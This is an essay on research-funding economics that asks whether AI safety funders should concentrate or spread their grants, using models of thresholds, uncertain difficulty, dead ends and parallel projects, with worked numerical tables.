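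In 2009, three schizophrenia consortia, each with roughly 2,700 to 3,300 cases, did much the same. The best result in their separate initial data was one consortium's variant on chromosome 6, which only just passed the cut-off. When the three combined their results, the same region passed by a wider margin. The 2025 depression study went much further, analysing data from 49 groups of participants of European ancestry, adding summary statistics from 24 more, and then including people of other ancestries. Because summary statistics are enough, a team can contribute its results without sharing individual participants' genetic data.

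The teams did need a shared question. Nine groups studying nine different disorders would have no results to combine, so this kind of threshold favours concentrating the *field's* effort on fewer agendas. Small funders can help by paying for common definitions and for the people who combine the data. An AI safety funder could require grantees to run the same tests and publish all their results in the same form, including those that fall short of significance, because omitting them would bias the combined result.

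### Several steps that must all succeed

Some agendas need several things to go right. Researchers might have to find a way to detect hidden goals in a small model, make it work on a large one, show that a model can't learn to evade it, and turn it into a tool developers can use. The first three steps may be worth little without the fourth.

Suppose an agenda has four stages and each must finish before the next begins. Each stage needs one unit of effort on average, and the amount is exponentially distributed, which means that the next bit of effort is as likely to finish the stage however much has already gone in. With x units in total, the chance of completing all four stages is

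P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6).

One unit of effort gives a 1.9% chance of success, 4 units give 57%, and 8 units give 96%. If a funder spreads 4 units evenly over four such agendas, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 7.4%. When effort x is very small, the chance of success is close to x⁴/24, so doubling the effort multiplies the chance by almost 16. The inflection point is at 3 units, and the efficient scale is about 4.9 units.

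Returns within each stage diminish from the start, so no single stage has a threshold. The flat beginning appears only when several stages follow one another. The next table varies the number of stages while keeping the average total effort at 4 units.

| Number of stages | One agenda with 4 units | One agenda with 1 unit | At least one success from four agendas with 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|---|
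| 1 | 63% | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 9% | 31% |
| 4 | 57% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 55% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

It makes no difference whether the funder concentrates or spreads money if an agenda has only one stage, but with eight stages, spreading it has almost no chance of success. Anyone who thinks an agenda has a threshold for this reason should be able to list the stages and explain why a result from the second or third would be useless by itself. Many AI safety agendas publish useful findings along the way, and to that extent their thresholds are weaker than in the model.

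LIGO is another example, although its components had to work simultaneously. Abbott explains that the shaking of the ground had to be reduced by about ten orders of magnitude before it reached the mirrors. A chain of pendulums provided seven of these and an actively controlled platform provided the other three. If funding had covered only the pendulums, the mirrors would still have shaken a thousand times too much.

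The strongest reason for a single funder here is that it can move money between stages. Suppose four funders each promise one unit to a different stage, and money left over from one stage can't be spent on another. Each stage then has a 63% chance of finishing within its grant, so all four have a 16% chance. One funder with the same 4 units has a 57% chance of finishing all four, because it can spend what is left from stages that finish early on stages that need more. Four funders could get the same result by pooling their money and letting one person manage it.

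Funders can also take turns, provided that finished stages remain usable after a grant ends. If four funders each give one unit to the same agenda in succession, and each new team starts where the last one stopped, the chance of success is again 57%. If each new team has to start over, because the previous one left no usable code or did not write down what it knew, the chance falls to 7.4%, no better than spreading the money over four agendas. Much of the case for concentration may therefore be a case for documentation and for grants long enough to finish a stage.

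It also matters whether the funder can see progress. A funder who can tell when a stage is complete can start all four agendas at once, wait for one to finish its first stage, and then move all effort to that one. In this model the chance of success with 4 units is still 57%, so spreading effort early does not reduce it. This result assumes that the next bit of effort is equally likely to finish a stage whichever agenda receives it, and that people can move between agendas without loss. Spreading does so much damage in the first calculation because the funder divides the money at the start and never reallocates it.

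### Evidence too weak to change a decision

Research can also be worth nothing because nobody acts on it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is safe. Releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one would be equally bad mistakes, so without more evidence the developer releases it and is right 70% of the time. An evaluation agenda produces a test that is equally likely to be correct whether the model is safe or dangerous.

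If the test is 60% accurate and the model fails it, the developer's confidence drops from 70% to 61%. That is still above half, so the developer releases the model, just as it would have after a pass, and the test has no value. If the test is 80% accurate, a failure lowers the developer's confidence to 37%, and the developer does not release the model. Following this test makes the developer right 80% of the time, up from 70%. The test is worth nothing until its accuracy exceeds 70%, after which each additional point of accuracy raises the developer's chance of being right by one point.

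*A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Radner and Stiglitz, 1984) proves a more general result that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when a person has none. If information is ever worth having, its marginal value must then rise at some point, so returns can't be diminishing throughout. When even small amounts of information have a cost, a person should buy either none or a substantial amount.

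Someone with no information takes the same action whatever the signal shows. A slightly informative signal changes how often each message comes up in each state of the world, but this doesn't affect the payoff if the action stays the same. Adjusting the action slightly in response barely helps either, because the original action was already the best one available and the payoff changes smoothly around it, so both effects are zero to first order.

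Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another Look at the Radner–Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, later examined the conditions behind the theorem. Roughly, the evidence must improve smoothly from pure noise, so that a little effort can shift beliefs only a little whatever it finds, and the best decision must not change abruptly at the first hint of evidence. Plenty of research fails these conditions. Suppose each unit of effort has a 1% chance of finding decisive proof and otherwise finds nothing. The first unit is then worth 1% of the value of knowing the truth, so the returns have no flat part at the start.

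The decision also switches abruptly if the developer starts out undecided between releasing and delaying. If a dangerous release is seven-thirds as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer who is 70% confident that the model is safe is exactly indifferent, and any test better than a coin toss has some value. If a dangerous release is nine times as bad, the same developer holds the model back by default and releases it only when more than 90% confident. Passing a test can make the developer that confident only if the test is more than about 79% accurate. The threshold therefore depends on the stakes and on what people already believe, which a research team can't change by working harder.

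As in genetics, separate teams can cross this threshold together. For the developer with equal stakes and 70% confidence, a single test that is 65% accurate is worthless because neither result would change the decision. But if two teams with different funders each produce such a test, the tests err independently, and the model fails both, the developer's confidence drops to 40% and the decision changes. With two independent tests, the developer is right about 74% of the time, and with four, 78%. Someone has to combine the results before the decision, but this costs much less than a large research programme.

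The threshold can also disappear when many people use the same evidence, because some will be nearly undecided and even weak evidence helps them. If users' confidence in their current choice is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a test that is 60% accurate improves the average user's chance of being right by 1 percentage point, one that is 70% accurate by 4 points, and one that is 80% accurate by 9. The gain is the square of the amount by which the test's accuracy exceeds 50%. When researchers build up accuracy by averaging noisy observations, that amount grows at first with the square root of the number of observations, so the average gain rises in proportion to effort from the start. A research agenda may therefore have a steep threshold if it serves one developer with a firm opinion, but hardly any if it serves dozens of developers, regulators and other researchers.

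## What happens when nobody knows where the threshold lies

Unlike the geneticists and physicists, AI safety funders cannot calculate a threshold in advance. An agenda might need 1, 10 or 100 units of effort. A funder who doesn't know the threshold has to average over all the possibilities, and the average of many sudden jumps at different points is a gradual curve.

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt published a model of such problems in which each has a difficulty, D. Spending D solves the problem completely, and spending any less achieves nothing. He meant the model for one-off problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasted these with giving every child a laptop, which is also hard but whose cost someone could estimate fairly well. The model ignores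 luck and treats all resources as alike, which he thought would make little difference.

### From a jump to a curve

His simplest case needs only two numbers, the least plausible difficulty, x, and the greatest, y. Between them, every doubling of effort is equally likely to contain the threshold. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that z units are enough is the share of the doublings between x and y that z has covered:

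chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 100 units, the range contains about 6.6 doublings, each with a 15% chance of containing the threshold. Going from 1 unit to 2 therefore adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success, while adding another 15 points by going from 32 to 64 takes 32 more units. Returns diminish from 1 unit onwards, and the curve is flat only below that, where success is impossible.

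Cotton-Barratt did not calculate an efficient scale, but it follows from his formula. The average return is ln(z/x) divided by z, times a constant. Its slope is zero when ln(z/x) = 1, so the efficient scale, below which a funder should back only one agenda, is e times x, or about 2.7x. (If y is less than 2.7x, the efficient scale is y itself.)

The efficient scale doesn't depend on y, the greatest plausible difficulty, because raising y lowers the chance of success by the same proportion at every level of effort within the range. A higher y does make the agenda a worse use of money. But to justify concentrating funding, someone would have to argue that the agenda can't turn out to be easy, not just that it might turn out to be enormously hard.

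The next table uses the earlier example of a funder with 30 units and ten agendas, and gives the expected number of successes for five ways of dividing the money. Every range of possible thresholds has its midpoint, in doublings, at 10 units, so a grant of 10 always has an even chance of success unless the threshold is known exactly.

| Plausible thresholds | Ten agendas, 3 units each | Six agendas, 5 each | Three agendas, 10 each | Two agendas, 15 each | One agenda, 30 units |
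|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 to 50 | 1.26 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 1 to 100 | 2.39 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

The even split is the worst of the five plans when the threshold is known to be 10, but the best when the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 100. The totals are the same even if the agendas share their difficulty, but shared difficulty matters a great deal to a funder who needs only one success.

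A funder who knows the threshold to within a factor of two should make fewer, larger grants than one who knows it exactly. When the range is 5 to 20, for example, two grants of 15 are slightly better than three of 10, because each includes a margin in case the threshold is higher than expected. But a funder who knows the threshold only to within a factor of ten should make many more grants than one who knows it exactly.

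### Beliefs without hard edges

Real beliefs about difficulty have no sharp cutoffs at x and y. A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the difficulty follows a bell curve. It has a spread, σ, and a median, m, and the threshold is equally likely to fall above or below m. The chance that z units are enough is Φ(u), where u = ln(z/m)/σ and Φ(u) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of u.

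To find the efficient scale, set the slope of Φ(u)/z to zero. The condition is

φ(u)/Φ(u) = σ,

where φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at u. There is no neat formula for the solution, but it is easy to find numerically. This table, like the last one, is fresh arithmetic and not Cotton-Barratt's own. Its last column supposes that the median is 10 units.

| Spread, σ | 90% of the belief lies between | Efficient scale | Chance of success at that scale | Agendas that 30 units would fund |
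|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.66 and 1.5 times the median | 1.3 times the median | 87% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 and 2.3 times | 1.3 times | 70% | 2 |
| 1 | 0.19 and 5.2 times | 0.74 times | 38% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 and 12 times | 0.23 times | 17% | 13 |
| 2 | 0.04 and 27 times | 0.04 times | 6% | 70 |

The efficient scale falls below the median threshold once σ passes about 0.8. At that point, the funder thinks the threshold could easily be a quarter of the median or nearly four times it. By σ = 2, the efficient grant is so small that it will probably fail, and the funder should make dozens of grants that size.

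The less we know about where the threshold lies, the smaller the range of effort over which returns increase. This is because each doubling of effort takes twice as many additional units as the one before, so it is worth more per unit only if it is more than twice as likely to contain the threshold. Someone who is almost certain that the threshold is close to 10 units will think it far more likely to lie between 4 and 8 than between 2 and 4. Someone with only a vague idea will think the two ranges about equally likely, so for them the step from 4 to 8 is worth about half as much per unit as the step from 2 to 4. If the threshold is lognormally distributed, returns stop increasing at 0.78 of the median when σ is 0.5, at 0.37 when σ is 1, and at 0.02 when σ is 2.

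The bottom rows deserve some suspicion. With σ = 2 and a median of 10 units, the funder has to believe that 0.43 units, less than a twentieth of the median, has a 6% chance of solving the whole problem. Cotton-Barratt's standard of ignorance requires even more uncertainty. He suggested that a problem qualifies if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% probability. A lognormal distribution meets that standard only if σ is about 3, which puts the efficient scale at 0.0003 of the median, but a log-uniform distribution can meet it with an efficient scale of 6% of the median.

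The two answers differ by a factor of almost 200 because the curves give different weight to the chance that the problem is extremely easy. Cotton-Barratt offered the log-uniform curve as a rough fit over the central range of difficulty, where he thought it was seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two. The efficient scale often lies outside that range, near the easy end. The direction of the effect is reliable, but the formulas are too imprecise for setting the size of a grant.

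The model needs little change to cover problems that may be impossible. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which sets out the model, asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked. He replied that one can multiply the value of the work by the chance that the task is possible, which does not change the efficient scale.

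### Mistaking a best guess for the answer

In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), Moorhouse, writing as finm, used the same log-uniform model to criticise an argument about AI alignment. People who make the argument treat alignment as all-or-nothing, estimate that the world will fall just short of solving it, and conclude that a focused extra push would make the difference. Moorhouse did not think people often put it so baldly, but he worried that some overestimate the chance that their own contribution will be decisive.

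Suppose others will spend 8 units on an agenda, the best guess of the threshold is 10, and a donor can add 2. If the threshold is exactly 10, the grant guarantees success. If it is instead log-uniformly distributed between 1 and 100, the grant raises the chance of success by ln(10/8)/ln(100), or about 5 percentage points. Treating the best guess as certain can also undervalue a grant. A donor with only 1 unit to add would conclude that the grant was worthless, when it would raise the chance of success by nearly 3 points.

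He called the right attitude "moderate fatalism", meaning that a person probably won't make the difference, but a small chance of doing so can still justify the work. He also pointed out that someone with a fixed budget who wants to complete at least one project should choose one with a known cost just within the budget over one with the same expected cost but a wide range of possible costs. A funder who doesn't know where the threshold lies may be right to spread its funding, but would usually be better off knowing.

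### When work has already begun

Most agendas in the catalogue of AI safety research have already received some effort. If an agenda has had z units without succeeding, and people would have recognised success, then its threshold must be higher than z. The funder can cut off the part of the range below z and share out the belief over what remains. Cotton-Barratt gives the chance that the next unit brings success, known as the hazard, as

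1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

With a range of 1 to 100 and 10 units already spent, the hazard is about 4% per unit, and the flat part of the curve has passed. Another 10 units would bring a 30% chance of success, and the 10 after that would add only 18 percentage points. A funder who takes over an agenda after others have spent more than its lowest plausible difficulty therefore faces diminishing returns immediately, even though the agenda still has a sharp threshold somewhere ahead.

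Someone who knew nothing about a problem's scale would reach the same conclusion without choosing x and y. Cotton-Barratt starts from a belief that favours no particular scale and updates it on z units of effort having failed. The result is a Pareto distribution with hazard α/z, where a larger α makes very high difficulties less likely. He says Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. If α is 1, doubling the effort so far always has an even chance of solving the problem, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

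Both versions assume that researchers learn nothing from their work except that they haven't finished. He acknowledged that this is often false. People may have little idea how hard fusion is, but they can see that another $100 won't solve it today. Similarly, a team that has built only the first part of a four-part method knows that its next few units of work won't finish it, so it does face a flat stretch. He answered that such a stretch has much less effect on the difference extra resources eventually make. This seems fair if others will continue the work, because someone has to get through the flat stretch anyway, but it is less help to a team with no other funder.

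### From one problem to a whole field

Most agendas contain several problems, sometimes dozens, ranging from easy to very hard, and solving any one of them may be useful. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) claims that returns in an area with many disparate problems grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit. The smooth curve here describes the actual returns, whereas in the log-uniform case it described only what a funder should expect from a result that was still all or nothing.

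The theory behind logarithmic returns assumes that problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that need about 1 unit of effort each, ten that need about 10 and ten that need about 100. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort, so the field as a whole has no significant threshold even though every problem in it has one.

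That holds if researchers do the easy problems first. Cotton-Barratt also considered researchers who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. One of his examples has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. The figures for parallel work at 200 units and above are his, and the rest are new calculations.

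| Total effort | Solved, all in parallel | Solved, one at a time in random order | Solved, easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | about 2 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | about 4 | 36 |
| 200 | 16 | about 8 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 58 | about 38 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 81 | about 77 | 94 |

Spreading effort across a hundred problems solves none of them with the first 99 units, because each problem gets less than the easiest one needs. This is the argument for concentration, and at 50 or 100 units it is correct. By 200 units, though, researchers who spread their effort have solved twice as many problems as those who pick one at random and stay with it until it is solved, because the second group keeps getting stuck on hard ones. Knowing which problems are easy helps more than either policy, so a funder with 200 units might do better to use some of them to find out.

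### What the historical record shows

Cotton-Barratt arrived at his law from theory, then found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had claimed a similar one in 1978. Rescher calls it Gibbon's Law in *Epistemetrics*, after the historian Edward Gibbon. He reasoned from the history of science, in which first-rate discoveries had come at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Exponential growth means that resources double at regular intervals, so if discoveries come at a steady rate, each doubling brings the same number of them.

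Cotton-Barratt added that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. He also cited manufacturing, where each doubling of total production tends to cut a product's cost by a fixed percentage. His law predicts this if makers learn in proportion to what they produce and separate improvements multiply. Later evidence on research productivity supports the same pattern. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the chip industry needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density every two years.

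These cases are good evidence that large, established fields have diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that the curve is logarithmic, because they compare different years and much else changes over decades. Cotton-Barratt conceded that it was unclear whether the depletion of easy discoveries fully explained the drug figures. None of the cases shows what would have happened if a funder had given a young field twice as much at the time.

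Young fields are also where he expected his law to fail. An exact logarithmic curve can't hold at the beginning, because it would give tiny amounts of effort a negative result. He thought early returns might be higher than the law predicts, and cited a study of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001), Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to each discipline with the total number. The logarithmic law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

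Under a square-root law, a field needs four times as many people to get twice as many first-rate contributors. Returns diminish more slowly than under the logarithmic law, but they still diminish from the first person onward. The case for thresholds depends on increasing returns in young fields, and Wagner-Döbler found those only in the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, which grew in proportion to effort or faster. He described this as scientific "mass production".

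The study is a limited guide to AI safety. As Cotton-Barratt noted, the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, and the ratio of returns to investment fluctuated a good deal over time. Nineteenth-century mathematicians also needed little more than paper. Finally, the study covers mathematics and physics, which both succeeded. Any fields that died because they never received enough effort to get going would have left few contributors to count.

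### When part of the cost is known

Ignorance about difficulty is seldom total, which gives defenders of concentration a good reply. An agenda may include a large amount of unavoidable routine work, and Cotton-Barratt lists this as a case where his model might fail. If a task combines a part of radically unknown difficulty with a predictable part that requires 1,000 units of effort, the total cannot plausibly be below 1,000, and many plausible totals may be only slightly above it. Expected returns are then zero up to 1,000 units and may rise steeply afterwards.

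In AI safety, the routine part might be training a large model from scratch so that researchers can test a method on it. They may not know whether the method will take one attempt or fifty, but they know roughly what the model costs.

Suppose each agenda has 10 units of routine work, followed by a puzzle that needs anywhere from 1 to 100 units. The chance of success with z units is ln(z − 10)/ln(100) for z between 11 and 110. The routine work raises the efficient scale from 2.7 units to 18.6. This increase of 15.9 exceeds the 10 units of routine work because a funder who has paid for that work on one agenda should spend more on its puzzle before starting another agenda. With 30 units and ten agendas, the even split now produces nothing, and so do three grants of 10. Two grants of 15 produce 0.70 expected successes, and a single grant of 30 produces 0.65.

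A small floor gives less reason to concentrate funding. If the routine work costs 1 unit, the efficient scale is 4.6 units, and 30 units are enough for six agendas. The threshold argument therefore depends on how the known cost compares with the unknown one. To estimate the known cost, a funder could ask a research team what it would have to pay for even if every idea worked at the first attempt. Teams can answer that much more reliably than they can predict how long success will take.

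The opposite exception is a slow method that is certain to work. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that people could complete by repetitive labour at a cost of 100,000, but that might have a quicker solution. Returns are then roughly logarithmic at first, with a jump at the end. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of a short cut, with a difficulty somewhere between 1 and 100 units, and otherwise takes exactly 100. A funder with 100 units and ten such agendas can expect 1.5 successes from looking for short cuts in all of them, compared with one from completing a single agenda the slow way. With only three agendas, looking for short cuts yields about 0.7 successes, so the funder should complete one agenda instead.

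A high floor, such as the cost of equipment, matters much less when agendas can share it. If one 10-unit model can serve every agenda, the funder in the earlier example can buy it once and divide the other 20 units among seven of the puzzles. The expected number of successes is then about 1.6, more than twice the number expected from two self-contained agendas.

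## When one successful agenda would be enough

So far the funder has wanted as many successes as possible, which makes sense when agendas address different problems. But many AI safety agendas are rival ways of solving the same problem, such as detecting hidden goals in a model, and once one works the others may add little. The funder then wants the best chance that at least one succeeds, which can mean dividing the money differently.

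In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) describe a distinctive feature of research: when several teams are looking for the same kind of thing, society gains mostly from the best result, and a second team that makes the same discovery adds nothing. They admit that this is an extreme version of the claim. In AI safety, a second method may be worth having as a check on the first, so the right aim probably gives some weight to further successes, but less than to the first.

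*All Eggs in One Basket* (Celik Katreniak, Khazanov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the aim can matter. An investor has $80 and two independent projects, and every dollar raises a project's chance of success by one percentage point. Putting all $80 into one project gives an 80% chance of success. Putting $40 into each leaves a 36% chance that both fail, so the chance of at least one success is only 64%. The expected number of successes is 0.8 either way. Splitting the money adds a 16% chance of two successes but raises the chance of none from 20% to 36%.

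Returns in this example are constant, with no threshold anywhere, and concentrating still wins. It goes against the usual advice that spreading money reduces risk. That advice fits shares in large companies, whose performance doesn't depend on how much one investor buys, but a research grant changes the project's chance of success. Celik Katreniak and colleagues prove that when success chances rise at a constant rate, every risk-averse investor should concentrate as far as possible. With S-shaped returns, such an investor should fund fewer projects than would maximise the expected return. A funder who needs only one success is an extreme case of risk aversion, because the second success is worth nothing. (They suggest that this may explain why venture capital funds hold so few companies, though the studies of such funds that they cite point in different directions.)

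### Rising and falling hazards

The general rule depends on the hazard, the chance that the next unit of effort brings success if none has come so far. Let H(x) be the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the first x units. An agenda with x units fails with probability exp(−H(x)). If agendas succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms, so the exponents add up:

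chance of at least one success = 1 − exp(−ΣH(x)),

where the sum runs over the agendas and x is each one's own share of the budget. The funder should therefore make the total cumulative hazard as large as possible. If the hazard rises with effort, the next unit does most good in the agenda that has already had the most, and the whole budget should go to one. If the hazard falls with effort, the next unit does most good in the agenda that has had the least, and the funder should spread.

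The function H(x) = (x/θ)^k covers both cases. Here θ is the effort that gives an agenda a 63% chance of success, and k determines whether the hazard rises or falls. The table shows the chance of at least one success when the funder divides a budget of θ equally among agendas.

| Hazard | One agenda | Two agendas | Ten agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to effort (k = 2) | 63% | 39% | 10% |
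| Constant (k = 1) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Falls with effort (k = 0.5) | 63% | 76% | 96% |

In the top row, each of ten agendas gets a tenth of θ and so has a cumulative hazard of 1/100. Together, their hazards add up to 1/10, compared with 1 for a single agenda that gets all of θ.

*Diversification Versus Concentration* (Beckmann, 1998) starts from the case in the middle row. Beckmann asked when a research organisation with limited capacity should concentrate its effort, and assumed a success curve of the form 1 − exp(−x/θ). He took this curve from search theory, where someone searching at random for a lost object is as likely to find it in the next hour as in the first, however long they have already searched. If agendas are identical, independent and follow this curve, the division of the budget makes no difference, so preferring one division requires some further reason. Beckmann compared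 the short run with the long run, and considered various ways in which projects can depend on each other.

One such reason is that some agendas are better than others. Suppose one agenda has a constant hazard of 0.04 per unit and another has 0.03. With 30 units, the better agenda alone gives a 70% chance of success, and an equal split gives 65%. The funder should put everything into the better agenda, even if the difference is slight, provided it knows which is better.

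The hazard rule and the efficient-scale rule can lead to different allocations. On the curve with k = 2 and a budget of 2θ, two agendas with θ each produce 1.26 expected successes, compared with 0.98 from one agenda with the whole budget, so a funder who counts every success should back two. But the chance of at least one success is 86% with two agendas and 98% with one, so the efficient scale no longer limits the grant for a funder who needs only one success. The hazard also keeps rising in the four-stage model, where several steps have to succeed in turn, so no budget is large enough for this funder to justify a second agenda of that kind. This is a stronger case for backing a single agenda than any based on total expected successes, but it assumes that the agenda can succeed at all.

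### Dead ends

Suppose two agendas each have an independent 50% chance of being viable, and a viable agenda needs 10 units of funding to succeed. With 20 units, a funder who puts everything into one agenda has a 50% chance of success, while one who gives 10 units to each has a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. With 15 units, funding one agenda still gives a 50% chance, but splitting the money evenly gives no chance, because 7.5 units is not enough for either.

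The risk of dead ends is a reason to fund a second agenda only if the funder can afford to take it past its threshold. Anyone who uses that risk to defend many small grants has to explain why small grants would be enough for the agendas that are viable.

The longer an agenda goes without success, the more likely it is to be a dead end. Its hazard therefore falls, even if it would be constant for an agenda known to be viable. In the next table, each agenda has a 50% chance of being a dead end and otherwise has the constant hazard of the neutral case.

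| Budget | One agenda | Two agendas | Ten agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 32% | 35% | 39% |
| 5θ | 50% | 71% | 89% |

Spreading the smaller budget helps only a little. It protects the funder against backing a single dead end, but leaves each viable agenda with so little money that it will probably fail. The larger budget is enough to bring a single agenda close to its highest possible chance of success, and spending more on that agenda would not help if it is a dead end.

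If the hazard of a viable agenda rises with effort, that favours concentrating funding, but the risk of a dead end favours spreading it. With k = 2 and an even chance of a dead end, the funder gets the most from each unit with grants of about 1.3θ. A budget of 2.6θ then gives a 65% chance of success with two agendas and 50% with one. If both agendas were certain to be viable, the same budget would give 97% with two and almost 100% with one. The better choice between one agenda and two can therefore change with the funder's view of whether the favoured agenda is a dead end, even if its view of the threshold stays the same.

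### Shared difficulty

All these calculations treat the agendas as independent. Suppose each agenda's threshold could lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units, with every doubling equally likely to contain it, as in the log-uniform curve. The funder has 27.2 units, enough to bring ten agendas to their efficient scale of about 2.7 units. Each agenda has its own threshold in that range if the difficulties are independent, but all ten have the same unknown threshold if they share one difficulty.

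| Agendas funded equally | Expected successes | At least one success, independent difficulties | At least one success, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 61% | 38% |
| 5 | 1.23 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 79% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 60% | 4% |

A funder who counts every success should fund ten agendas whether their difficulties are independent or shared. For a funder who needs only one success, funding ten agendas gives a 79% chance of at least one if the difficulties are independent and 14% if they are shared. When the threshold is shared, ten equal grants all succeed or all fail. Only the largest grant matters in that case, so a funder who needs one success should put the whole budget into one agenda.

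The last two columns assume the same uncertainty about each agenda, with a threshold that could be a thousand times higher at one end of its range than at the other. Whether uncertainty favours spreading or concentrating therefore depends on what is uncertain. Uncertainty about which agendas are easy favours spreading, as does uncertainty about which are viable, as long as the budget can cover more than one threshold. The case for concentrating is stronger when the uncertainty is about how hard the whole problem is.

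Funders will rarely know whether the difficulty is shared. If there is an even chance that it is in this example, funding one agenda gives a 48% chance of success, funding three or four gives 50%, and funding ten gives 47%. The number of agendas hardly matters on this measure, which is useful to know before spending months on the decision.

If several agendas rest on the same false assumption, concentrating the money on one of them doesn't help, and the funder needs an agenda that doesn't depend on that assumption. Concentrating the money does help if the agendas are hard for the same reason, such as the size of the networks that researchers have to understand.

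One agenda's failure can also make another's success more likely. Dasgupta and Maskin note that in basic research there is sometimes only one right approach, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. Suppose ten agendas each have a 10% chance of being viable, a viable one needs 3 units of funding to succeed, and the funder has 30. Backing a single agenda gives a 10% chance of success. Backing all ten also gives 10% if either all of them are viable or none are, but 65% if their prospects are independent and 100% if exactly one is viable.

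### Projects that are too similar

A list of ten agendas may contain much less variety than it appears to. Dasgupta and Maskin's model gives a reason to expect this when researchers choose their own projects. In the model, two teams each pick a project. Similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits from the better result, but the team that produces it takes the whole reward. The teams therefore choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

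A team competing for a prize may copy its rival's project because choosing a different one makes it more likely that the rival will succeed when the team fails, which benefits society but not the team. Suppose that a rival's project has a 40% chance of success, and that the teams split the prize if both succeed. If a second team does exactly the same project, both succeed or fail together, so the second team can expect 20% of the prize. If it instead picks an independent project with a 20% chance, society's chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 52%, but the team's expected share falls to 16%: a 12% chance of winning alone, plus half the prize in the 8% of cases where both succeed.

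Although the model is about firms, Dasgupta and Maskin think much the same applies to academic science, where the reward goes to whoever is first. They tentatively conclude that academics' projects are far too similar. Other models give different results. According to *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, firms that can pre-empt their rivals may make research too diverse. In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. These are all theoretical results about incentives, and none measures how similar AI safety agendas are.

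The case for variety also leaves the question of thresholds open. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that running projects in parallel need not be wasteful, but that it is best to pursue only one when increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification. For most of the paper, they choose cost curves that avoid this complication. A funder who accepts both points would still want to know whether two agendas are likely to fail for the same reason before counting them as two separate chances of success.

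### In parallel or in turn

A funder doesn't have to decide at the start which agenda to fund to completion. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), part of the RAND Corporation's work on US Air Force research policy, recommended running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. Nelson thought the case for this was clearest when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

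Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes an example from Nelson's 1961 paper. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and any of several designs might serve. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. A design has a 40% chance of turning out to be good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of needing another $100 million and 50 months. After testing the prototypes, the Air Force develops only one design.

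| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two in parallel | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves more than that on average, because it makes an expensive design less likely. Two prototypes are therefore both cheaper and quicker than one. Nelson found that three were best if each month of delay cost $1 million. (The row for three in parallel is worked out here from his assumptions.)

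The last row shows the plan that Scherer objected Nelson had left out, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first disappoints. Nelson had compared parallel plans only with a single attempt. Scherer's plan is the cheapest of the four and also the slowest. On these figures, it beats two or three parallel prototypes only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer concludes that the more valuable the result, the stronger the case for working in parallel. The case for running projects one after another gets stronger if one project teaches researchers something that improves the next.

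A funder can also mix the two. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17, and stops as soon as one succeeds. Starting with few projects saves money when success comes early, though moderate departures from the schedule cost little.

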